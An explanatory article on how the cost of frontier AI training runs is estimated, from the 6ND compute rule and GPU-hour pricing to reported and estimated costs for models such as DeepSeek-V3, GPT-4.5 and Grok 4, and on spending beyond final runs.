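# The cost of frontier AI training runs, and what a larger compute budget changes

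## What is a training run, and how is its cost calculated?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the process that sets them. The developer gives the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of words takes a huge amount of arithmetic, which developers spread over thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The cost of a training run is mostly the cost of using those chips. Published figures range from a few million dollars to estimates in the billions. Most of the variation comes from how much arithmetic each run involved, but some comes from different ways of pricing the same arithmetic.

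Before training starts, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it usable, partly by training it to imitate good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it based on its scores. Pre-training and post-training together make up the final training run, and most published costs are for that run.

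Few developers publish enough detail for outsiders to check the calculation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did so for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the model's size, the amount of text, the type of chip and the number of GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million, more than 95% of which was pre-training, is equivalent to one chip running for about 318 years.

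### Counting the arithmetic

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. (FLOP/s, with the slash, is a speed.) For most language models a short rule gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) gives a rule for estimating the compute a training run needs. To make a prediction, the model passes each token through its layers, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. The software then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about four FLOP per parameter per token, twice as many as the forward pass, because at every layer the software has to calculate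 how the error depends on both the layer's parameters and its inputs. The total is about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the rule is usually written as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The word "active" is there because of models like V3. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but most of them sit in separate blocks that engineers call experts. At each layer that has experts, a token goes to one that every token uses and to eight of 256 others. As a result only 37 billion parameters do any work on a given token. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

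6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 3.3 trillion trillion operations (3.3 × 10^24). Using the total parameter count by mistake would give an answer 18 times too high.

The 6ND rule omits some computation, mainly that of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the tokens before it. This computation grows with the length of the text in view. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because it was small in the models they studied, but it is somewhat larger in V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that 2,048 chips processed about 272.8 billion tokens a day, which by the 6ND rule means 342 trillion FLOP per second on each chip. DeepSeek's own count, which includes attention, is 385 trillion. The rule is therefore about a ninth too low for this model, a minor error compared with the others in a cost estimate.

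Reinforcement learning needs a separate count because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Each generated token takes roughly another two FLOP per active parameter, or more where attention requires a lot of compute. This hardly affects the total for DeepSeek-V3, which used only 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training.

If a developer keeps the number of parameters or tokens secret, an analyst can instead estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the job achieved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a large database of AI models, applies this method to OpenAI's image model ImageGPT on its methods page, *Estimation*. OpenAI disclosed that the run took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100, an older chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Assuming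 the job achieved 30% of that peak, the run used about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations directly when it can, because the hardware method nearly always requires guessing that percentage.

### From arithmetic to dollars

The percentage is the utilisation: the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training job actually achieves. With it, two steps lead from training compute to money. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so:

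GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower links between chips, made to comply with regulations. The H800's peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. At that speed, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training. By the 6ND rule, they did about 3.3 × 10^24, so utilisation was about 35%. The calculation also works in reverse. A chip at 35% of its peak does about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so pre-training takes about 2.7 million chip-hours and costs about $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Two short later stages bring the total to $5.576 million. DeepSeek published that figure, which set off a public dispute over what it leaves out.

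The $2 is DeepSeek's assumption about the hourly rental price of an H800. The company describes the cluster as its own, so the $5.576 million is an estimate of what the chips' time would cost to rent, and DeepSeek may not have paid that amount.

A utilisation of 35% is within the 30–50% range that Epoch AI gives as typical for large distributed runs. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Splitting a model into experts adds to the waiting, because the eight experts that a token needs usually sit on several machines. Epoch AI estimated, on pessimistic assumptions about the network, that sending tokens to their experts in the forward pass would have taken more than 11 days of V3's 55-day run. On the same assumptions, it estimated that all such traffic could have taken longer than the run itself. DeepSeek avoided this by overlapping communication with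 calculation and by restricting each token to experts on at most four machines. In a typical training step of 19.9 seconds, the engineers still measured about two seconds of "bubbles", when chips in the chain had nothing to work on.

There are several other defensible utilisation figures for this run. DeepSeek's engineers give 38.9% when they count attention to earlier tokens only, and 43.7% when they count the whole attention table, including the half for later tokens, which the model has to ignore. Epoch AI's figure is 23%. It used the simple 6ND count but divided by a peak of 1,500 trillion FLOP/s, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster. Epoch AI also assumed a slower variant of the H800 than the one DeepSeek later described. Using the faster variant's 8-bit peak, the figure would be nearer 17%. These differences don't change the hours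 used or the dollar cost. But an estimate that mixes conventions, by combining a 35% utilisation with an 8-bit peak, will make a run look much cheaper than it was.

### What a dollar buys

V3's training compute divided by its published cost is about 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and $5 billion buys about 3 × 10^27.

The calculation is less realistic for the larger budget. Five billion dollars at $2 an hour buys 2.5 billion GPU-hours. A developer would need about 1.9 million H800s running together to use those hours in roughly 54 days, the time V3's pre-training took, and nobody rents that many chips by the hour. As DeepSeek's engineers point out, a part is also more likely to fail in a larger cluster, and each failure can force a costly restart. The thousandfold ratio is still a fair first approximation if both runs use the same kind of chip,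 at the same price, and keep it equally busy.

Epoch AI tracked the AI chips that customers bought between 2023 and the end of 2025 and found that peak performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300, which made up the largest share of spending in late 2025, offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. These figures use speeds from specification sheets, so a real training job may gain more or less.

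Lower-precision arithmetic is a separate source of savings. Epoch AI's index multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore save on top of the 49%, if the extra rounding doesn't harm the model too much. DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, before using it for V3. The loss in accuracy compared with 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%. Part of V3's low cost therefore comes from engineering that another developer with the same chips might not have managed.

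Rental prices have not fallen with the chips' cost per operation. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a rental-market study by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53. At $2.74 an hour and V3's utilisation, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP, a quarter less than at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

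Renting a newer chip does not guarantee more computation per dollar either. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied price of the B200, from the generation after the H100, at $9.52 an hour in late November 2026. That is about three and a half times the October H100 price, while the B200's peak 16-bit speed is only two to two and a half times as high. The comparison is rough, because the two prices are six weeks apart and may not measure the same thing. It fits SemiAnalysis's remark earlier in the year that training jobs can get their best value from H100s, which helps explain why demand for a chip launched in 2022 was still strong.

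### Three prices for the same run

The calculation so far assumes that the developer rents its chips. The main alternatives come from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which estimates the training costs of dozens of leading models and sets out the formulas that most later estimates use in some form.

The easiest method is to multiply GPU-hours by an hourly cloud rental price. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), the same team's plain-language summary, notes that this price already covers electricity and networking. Choosing the price is harder. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that customers can often negotiate well below the listed rate, so they used the discounted price for a three-year commitment as their default, even for runs lasting a few weeks. The method overstates the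 cost for most of the largest developers, because the rental price includes the cloud company's profit and these developers either own their chips or have private agreements.

Amortised cost is the method that Cottier and colleagues prefer. It charges the run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run is using it, plus electricity. They start from the price of the chip, multiply by 1.64 for the rest of the server (processors, memory, the maker's margin) and by 1.23 for the network that joins the servers. They then assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, which leaves it with about 72% of its price after a year. For a run of a few weeks or months the formula simplifies to:

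amortised hardware cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × chip-years used × 0.32

Electricity is a separate cost. It equals the power the servers draw, raised somewhat to cover cooling and power distribution, multiplied by the hours they run and the price per kilowatt-hour.

Purchase cost is the full price of the cluster, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the cost of each chip, including its share of the servers and network. It is far larger than the amortised cost because the cluster can still be used after any one run ends. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million in amortised hardware and energy and $800 million to acquire the hardware. Either figure could be reported as the cost of training GPT-4. The amortised figure is a better guide to the resources the run used up, while the purchase cost is a better guide to how much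 money a company needed before it could begin.

The same formulas give DeepSeek-V3 an amortised cost of about $4.5 million to $6.1 million, a range that includes the rental figure of $5.6 million. This calculation uses the H100's price in place of the H800's. Epoch AI puts the 2024 price of an H100 at $28,000. Server and network costs bring that to about $56,500 per chip, or roughly $116 million for all 2,048 chips. The run used 318 chip-years, so the amortised hardware cost is about $5.8 million if the chips were new at the start and $4.2 million if they were a year old. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds less than $300,000.

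The two methods usually differ more than this. Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, costs based on cloud prices were about twice the amortised costs. The methods agree on V3 because $2 an hour is a low rental rate, barely more than the value a chip would lose in that hour. At the advertised rates of October 2026, the rental figure for V3 would be $9.8 million, which would restore the usual gap.

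The weak point of the amortised method is its depreciation rule, under which a three-year-old chip should be worth 38% of its original price. SemiAnalysis found customers in early 2026 renewing H100 contracts at the same hourly rate they had signed two or three years before. An owner who trains on such chips gives up that rent, so in a shortage the market price is arguably the truer cost. Cottier and colleagues tested other depreciation rates within the range the hardware data supported, and their estimates changed by only 10% to 15%, but that range does not cover a market in which old chips keep their full value.

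All three methods cover the final training run but exclude buildings, training data purchases, and the staff and experiments used to develop the model.

### How wide the estimates are

When a developer reports its GPU-hours, as DeepSeek did, an analyst only has to assume an hourly price. Most developers of closed models don't report GPU-hours, so the analyst also has to assume a utilisation. The table shows what a run of V3's size, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would cost on H100s at different utilisations and hourly rates. The rates are the October 2025 contract price, DeepSeek's assumed price, and the October 2026 transaction and advertised prices.

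| Utilisation | $1.70 per hour | $2.00 per hour | $2.74 per hour | $3.53 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $5.2 million | $6.2 million | $8.4 million | $10.9 million |
| 40% | $3.9 million | $4.6 million | $6.3 million | $8.1 million |
| 50% | $3.1 million | $3.7 million | $5.1 million | $6.5 million |

The highest figure is about three and a half times the lowest, even though every entry is for the same amount of arithmetic on the same chip and uses only ordinary values. If the training compute is also uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, the range widens to between about $1 million and $33 million.

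Cottier and colleagues found similarly wide uncertainty with a simulation that drew each input at random from a plausible range. For models trained on GPUs, their 90% interval for amortised cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. For GPT-4, with a central estimate of $40 million, that means $12 million to $160 million. The interval for Google's models is wider, at 0.2 to 5 times, because Google trains on its own chips, which it did not sell at the time, so outsiders have to guess what they cost to make. Purchase cost is less uncertain, to within a factor of two for GPUs, because it does not depend on how long the run lasted.

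The team could check its method against known costs in only two cases. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a model from 2022, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $700,000. For BLOOM, an open multilingual model from the same year, the developers disclosed the budget of the whole project, and the final run's share of the project's energy use suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. The cloud method gave about $2 million and the amortised method $800,000. The amortised estimate was too low both times, but two cases prove little, and these were small, old runs by organisations unlike today's largest developers.

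The compute can be far more uncertain than the price. In Epoch AI's database, a compute estimate graded "confident" is probably within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run.

For some closed models even that information is missing, so Epoch AI infers the training compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to reach the same scores. These estimates already assume a relation between compute and scores, so they cannot be evidence for it, and Epoch AI advises researchers who study that relation to exclude them.

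## What have recent models been reported to cost?

The final training runs of recent Chinese open-weight models would have cost about $5 million to $16 million each, if their computing cost as much per operation as DeepSeek-V3's did. Outside estimates for the most expensive closed models reach $400 million to $500 million. The evidence is much stronger for the open-weight models, because their developers often publish the number of parameters and tokens, which is enough to calculate the compute. For closed models, analysts usually rely on a remark by an executive, a guess at the size of a cluster, or a set of benchmark scores.

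In the last column of the table, "disclosed" means the developer gave the figure, "calculated" means it follows from a model size and token count the developer published, and "estimate" means an outsider had to guess at least one of the main inputs. Costs in brackets come from dividing the compute in the same row by V3's rate, about 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and are not reported spending. The table lists open-weight models first.

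| Model | Date | Training FLOP | Cost | What the figures cover | Who gave them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | ($64 million) | Pre-training | Calculated (Epoch AI) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million | FLOP: pre-training. Cost: whole final run at $2 per GPU-hour | Cost disclosed (DeepSeek); FLOP calculated |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | – | $0.29 million | Reinforcement learning on top of V3 | Disclosed (DeepSeek) |
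| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Apr 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | ($8 million) | Pre-training | Calculated |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | – | $0.53 million | Reinforcement learning only | Disclosed (MiniMax) |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | ($5 million) | Pre-training | Calculated |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | ($7 million) | Pre-training | Calculated |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | – | $4.6 million | Unclear | Estimate (unnamed source in the press) |
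| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 6.8 × 10^24 | ($12 million) | Pre-training | Calculated |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | ($16 million) | Pre-training | Calculated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | "A few tens of millions" | Undefined | Cost disclosed (Anthropic); FLOP estimate (Epoch AI) |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, probably too low | About $400 million | Final run at rental prices | Estimate (Epoch AI) |
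| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | ($780 million) | Final run | Estimate (Epoch AI) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | ($250 million) | Final run | Estimate, speculative (Epoch AI) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | Final run | Estimate (Epoch AI) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | ($2.2 billion) | Pre-training | Estimate, speculative (forum post) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | – | – | Only the hardware: more than 100,000 GPUs | Disclosed (OpenAI) |

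### Open-weight models

DeepSeek-V3 is the only open-weight model in the table whose developer published a price for the whole final training run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, needed about three times V3's compute by the 6ND rule. The table's $16 million estimate for V4-Pro assumes that DeepSeek kept its chips as busy as it did for V3 and paid about the same for them.

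Other developers may have a higher cost per FLOP than V3's. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, converted FLOP to dollars for two Chinese companies, assuming pre-training utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. They set utilisation below Epoch AI's usual assumption because the H800 has slower memory and links. On those assumptions, pre-training V4-Pro on H800s would cost between $12 million and $55 million. V3's cost per FLOP would put the total near the low end of that range.

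Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies slightly less training compute than V3's. The $4.6 million often quoted for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model built on K2, comes from a November 2025 CNBC report that cited an unnamed source, and CNBC could not verify the figure. A few days later, Moonshot said in a public question-and-answer session that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because so much of it went on research and experiments. That amount is plausible for K2's pre-training alone, which would cost about $5 million at V3's rate, but it is unclear whether it was meant to cover that pre-training, the later reasoning training, or both.

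The two smallest costs in the table, for DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M1, cover only reinforcement learning on an existing model. R1 starts from V3, so a developer starting from scratch would pay for both, about $5.9 million in total. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats V3 and R1 as one model for the same reason.

MiniMax and Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their listing documents provide a rare check on reported training costs. Over a recent twelve-month period, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. No training run in that period can have cost more than its developer's total, except that Z.ai's total leaves out hardware it owns.

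The likely amounts are far smaller. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of the total at MiniMax, or about $32 million, and 12.3% at Z.ai, or about $27 million. Each sum covers a full year of releases. The largest item at MiniMax seems to have been Hailuo 02, a video generator, at about $18 million (90% interval $5 million to $51 million). Everything MiniMax released in 2025 outside the Hailuo family comes to about $17 million. These sums are estimated from FLOP counts, some of them guessed, so only the totals in the listing documents are firm.

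### Closed models

Anthropic has given rough training costs for two of its Claude models. Epoch AI quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and the company later gave "a few tens of millions of dollars" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither statement specifies which expenses are included. Amodei added that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. This matters because a developer that trains one model on another's output can easily leave the other model's cost out of the total.

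Epoch AI derived Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, from the training cost Anthropic gave, so the two numbers in that row are not independent evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet allows a better check because Epoch AI inferred its compute, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, from benchmark scores, not from a reported cost. At V3's cost per FLOP, that much compute would cost $61 million, which roughly fits Amodei's remark.

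Inferring training compute from benchmark scores is imprecise. Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each out in turn and estimating its compute from its scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. An overestimate is expected for an efficient developer, because its model will score like one that used more compute. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because their scores also depend on how much computing they do when answering.

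Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5 from the hardware used. It judged that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third party's estimate. It put the length of the run at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the three ranges gives about 185 million GPU-hours and $390 million, in line with the $400 million usually quoted. The run would have cost $130 million if all three inputs were at the low end, and $1.2 billion if all were at the high end. Neither is likely, because errors in three separate guesses tend to offset one another.

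The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 doesn't fit the hardware estimate. Epoch AI lists the model at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the figure "low-precision". But 185 million H100-hours would produce that total only if the chips ran at about 10% of their peak. At 35% of peak, as for V3, they would produce about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI considers its evidence on the cluster better than its evidence on the FLOP, so the listed compute is probably too low and the dollar figure is safer to use.

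Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a lower figure for GPT-4.5, $200 million for pre-training, in a worked example, but a note in the same article puts the model's cost only slightly below Grok 4's. The article mainly concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it came out six months later and beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Release order is therefore a poor guide to what each of a company's models cost.

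Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has the most detailed outside estimate. Epoch AI estimated that the training run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled it up. Pricing those hours at a rental rate of $1.90 to $2.20 each gave a cost of $490 million, as did charging for depreciation and electricity. Both calculations start from the 246 million hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that figure, and Epoch AI warns that the xAI statements behind it are often vague. Electricity was a minor part of the cost. The run used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours, which comes to between $25 million and $62 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

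Epoch AI also puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To do that in 246 million hours, H100s would have to average 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range for a large run. Some use of faster 8-bit arithmetic or an error in either estimate could explain this. Together the two estimates imply 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, against V3's 6 × 10^17. Because of this difference in compute per dollar, the table lists Grok 3 at a bracketed $780 million and Grok 4, with slightly more compute, at $490 million, but there is no reason to think that Grok 3 cost more.

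Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 has the weakest support of any of its estimates in the table. Epoch AI reasoned that Opus 4 was a larger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that Anthropic almost certainly trained it at a larger scale, and that its compute could be comparable to that of GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. Epoch AI therefore estimated that training Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

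### Which comparisons are fair

The calculated FLOP figures for open-weight models are the easiest to compare, because they all apply the same rule to numbers the developers published. By these figures, Meta used nearly 12 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used for V3 five months later. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text. Most of the gap comes from Llama's design, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses only 37 billion.

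It is also reasonable to compare V3 with Grok 4 in dollars, because both figures cover a final run and assume about $2 per GPU-hour, and the chips are nearly the same. Grok 4 took about 88 times as many GPU-hours as V3 and cost about 88 times as much. The comparison is weakened by the fact that xAI, unlike DeepSeek, did not report its GPU-hours.

GPT-4.5 probably cost roughly five times as much to train as GPT-4. The estimates of $40 million for GPT-4 and $400 million for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of ten, partly because they measure cost differently. The GPT-4 estimate, from Cottier and colleagues, is an amortised cost, while the GPT-4.5 estimate uses rental prices, which came out about twice as high in Cottier and colleagues' data.

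Anthropic's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a "few tens of millions" of dollars, allows only a rough comparison. By that figure, the model cost several times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and perhaps a tenth as much as GPT-4.5. A more precise comparison would require knowing whether Anthropic counted post-training and what price it assigned to its chips.

Comparing the cost of one training run with a company's annual spending is common but especially unfair. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, about 900 times DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3, but DeepSeek's figure excludes the kind of experiments that account for most of OpenAI's.

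### The largest runs of 2026

Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, has the highest compute figure in the table, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and about the weakest evidence. The figure comes from a forum post whose author estimated how large a model the memory of 2026's chips could serve at an acceptable speed, and how much compute a developer would have for pre-training it. The author arrived at a model with about 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active, then guessed that Mythos 5 is such a model and found its price to customers consistent with that size. By the 6ND rule, these numbers imply about 170 trillion training tokens, more than 11 times V3's. None of this relies on anything Anthropic disclosed about the run, so the figure is better read as an estimate of what was feasible in 2026 than as a measurement of Mythos 5.

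It is still useful to price a run of that size. At V3's rate it would cost $2.2 billion, but other reasonable assumptions change the answer a great deal:

| Assumption | Cost of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| V3's chips and utilisation at $2 per hour | $2.2 billion |
| The same at $2.74 per hour, the October 2026 transaction price | $3.0 billion |
| The FLOP per dollar implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 | $1.3 billion |
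| V3's rate improved 2.3 times, the GB300's gain over the H100 in performance per dollar | $1.0 billion |
| 15% utilisation at $3 per hour, the unfavourable end of Denain and Wu's ranges | $7.3 billion |

Anthropic probably did not pay the price in the last row, which is based on two unfavourable assumptions that Denain and Wu chose for much smaller Chinese companies. The lower figures are more relevant to a developer with new chips and long contracts. Anthropic also trains on chips designed by Google and Amazon, and outsiders know less about what those cost.

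The forum estimate covers only pre-training, so reinforcement learning would add to the cost. Chips do much less arithmetic per hour when a model is generating its own attempts. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for this stage in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix, so the figure is very uncertain. At 10%, each operation costs three and a half times as much as at V3's 35%, so reinforcement learning with a quarter of the pre-training compute would nearly double the total cost.

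OpenAI has disclosed the hardware used to train GPT-6 Astra, but not the compute or the cost. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the training run was the company's largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number and identified the chips as Grace Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

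OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The article at one point describes the GPUs as 100,000 server racks, which must be a misreading. Each rack of this type holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million. The largest known data centre in November 2026 had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

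Estimating Astra's cost requires guessing how long the run lasted. If 100,000 GPUs ran for 90 to 165 days, the range Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, the run took 216 million to 396 million GPU-hours. Blackwell chips have two to two and a half times the H100's 16-bit speed. At V3's utilisation, that gives between 5 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, so Astra may have used anywhere from about as much compute as Grok 4 to more than twice as much. At $4 to $5 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek's $2 rate scaled up for the faster chip, the run would have cost $0.9 billion to $2.0 billion. At the $9.52 an hour that EconoTimes reported for the B200 in late November 2026, it would have cost $2.1 billion to $3.8 billion, but a customer of OpenAI's size is unlikely to have paid a short-term price set during a shortage.

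### Has a single run cost several billion dollars?

The highest cost estimate with a published method for a single training run is Epoch AI's $490 million for Grok 4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's model database over time, counting amortised hardware and energy in 2023 dollars. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost.

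The database could easily have missed a more expensive run, because it covers only models that developers have announced and has cost estimates for only some of those. A version of Epoch AI's research overview from the summer of 2026 or later still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, a year after the model's release. That page may be out of date, since the largest data centre it mentions has less than half the capacity of the one in *Trends in AI*.

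A run costing more than $1 billion by late 2026 would fit the trend. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training has been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, Grok 4's $490 million would become about $1.7 billion in twelve months. The largest developers could also afford such a run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes serving customers and all experiments, but a $2.2 billion run would be less than a quarter of it.

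Some of the multi-billion-dollar figures quoted for training are the cost of buying the hardware. In 2024, an H100 with its share of the server and network cost $56,500, which puts a cluster of 100,000 chips at $5.7 billion. OpenAI or its suppliers must have spent at least about that much on the machines that trained Astra, but only part of that spending counts toward the cost of the run.

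## How much is spent beyond the final run?

Most of what AI companies spend on computing for model development goes on work other than final training runs. At the three companies where Epoch AI could make the comparison, final runs accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of this spending. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and text generated by one model to train another. These figures exclude salaries and purchased data.

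### What a final-run figure leaves out

The cost figure for a released model normally excludes earlier experiments, which are usually the largest omission. Before committing to a big run, a developer trains many small models to compare designs, mixtures of training text and settings. The figure also normally excludes larger runs that fail or produce a model the company decides not to release.

Synthetic data, which is training text generated by a model, also costs money to produce. At two FLOP per active parameter per token, a model of DeepSeek-V3's size needs 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. That is about 2% of V3's pre-training compute, but a larger share of the cost because utilisation is low during text generation. The model that generates the data also costs money to develop. According to *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, from the newsletter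 Interconnects, DeepSeek used an early reasoning model, R1 Lite, to generate some of V3's training data, and V3's $5.6 million figure does not include the cost of developing R1 Lite.

Staff can cost more than a cheap final run. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists 139 technical authors, and Interconnects estimates that such a team could cost well over $10 million a year, about twice the cost of the final run. Purchased data is harder to price, and Cottier and colleagues leave it out of even their most complete estimates.

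A cost estimate for the final run also covers only the hours the run used. The company pays for its chips the rest of the time too, including when they sit idle between jobs or while engineers look for a bug.

### Why developers experiment before a large run

A large run occupies a developer's best chips for months, and a bad design choice may not become apparent until much of the money has been spent. Developers reduce this risk by testing ideas on small models first. They train the old design and the new one at several small sizes, fit a curve to each set of results, and check whether the new design keeps its advantage as the models grow. They test several sizes because some ideas help small models but not large ones.

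Interconnects describes a typical search as thousands of runs on models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The training text ranges from about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, to a trillion tokens. At V3's rate of 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the smallest of these runs costs about $200 and the largest about $70,000. A thousand of the smallest would add $200,000 to V3's bill, but a thousand of the largest would add $70 million, more than 12 times the cost of the final run. The cost of a search therefore depends mostly on how many ideas reach the larger tests.

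Post-training also requires many trial runs. Tülu 3, an openly published post-training recipe, reports fine-tuning about 1,000 models before settling on a method. Only one of those runs would count towards the final model's compute.

Some of the work is done long before the model that benefits from it. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation by about 93%, first appeared in V2 in May 2024. It took a team several months to develop, according to SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). V3 uses the same design, but its published cost excludes that work.

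### OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of that.

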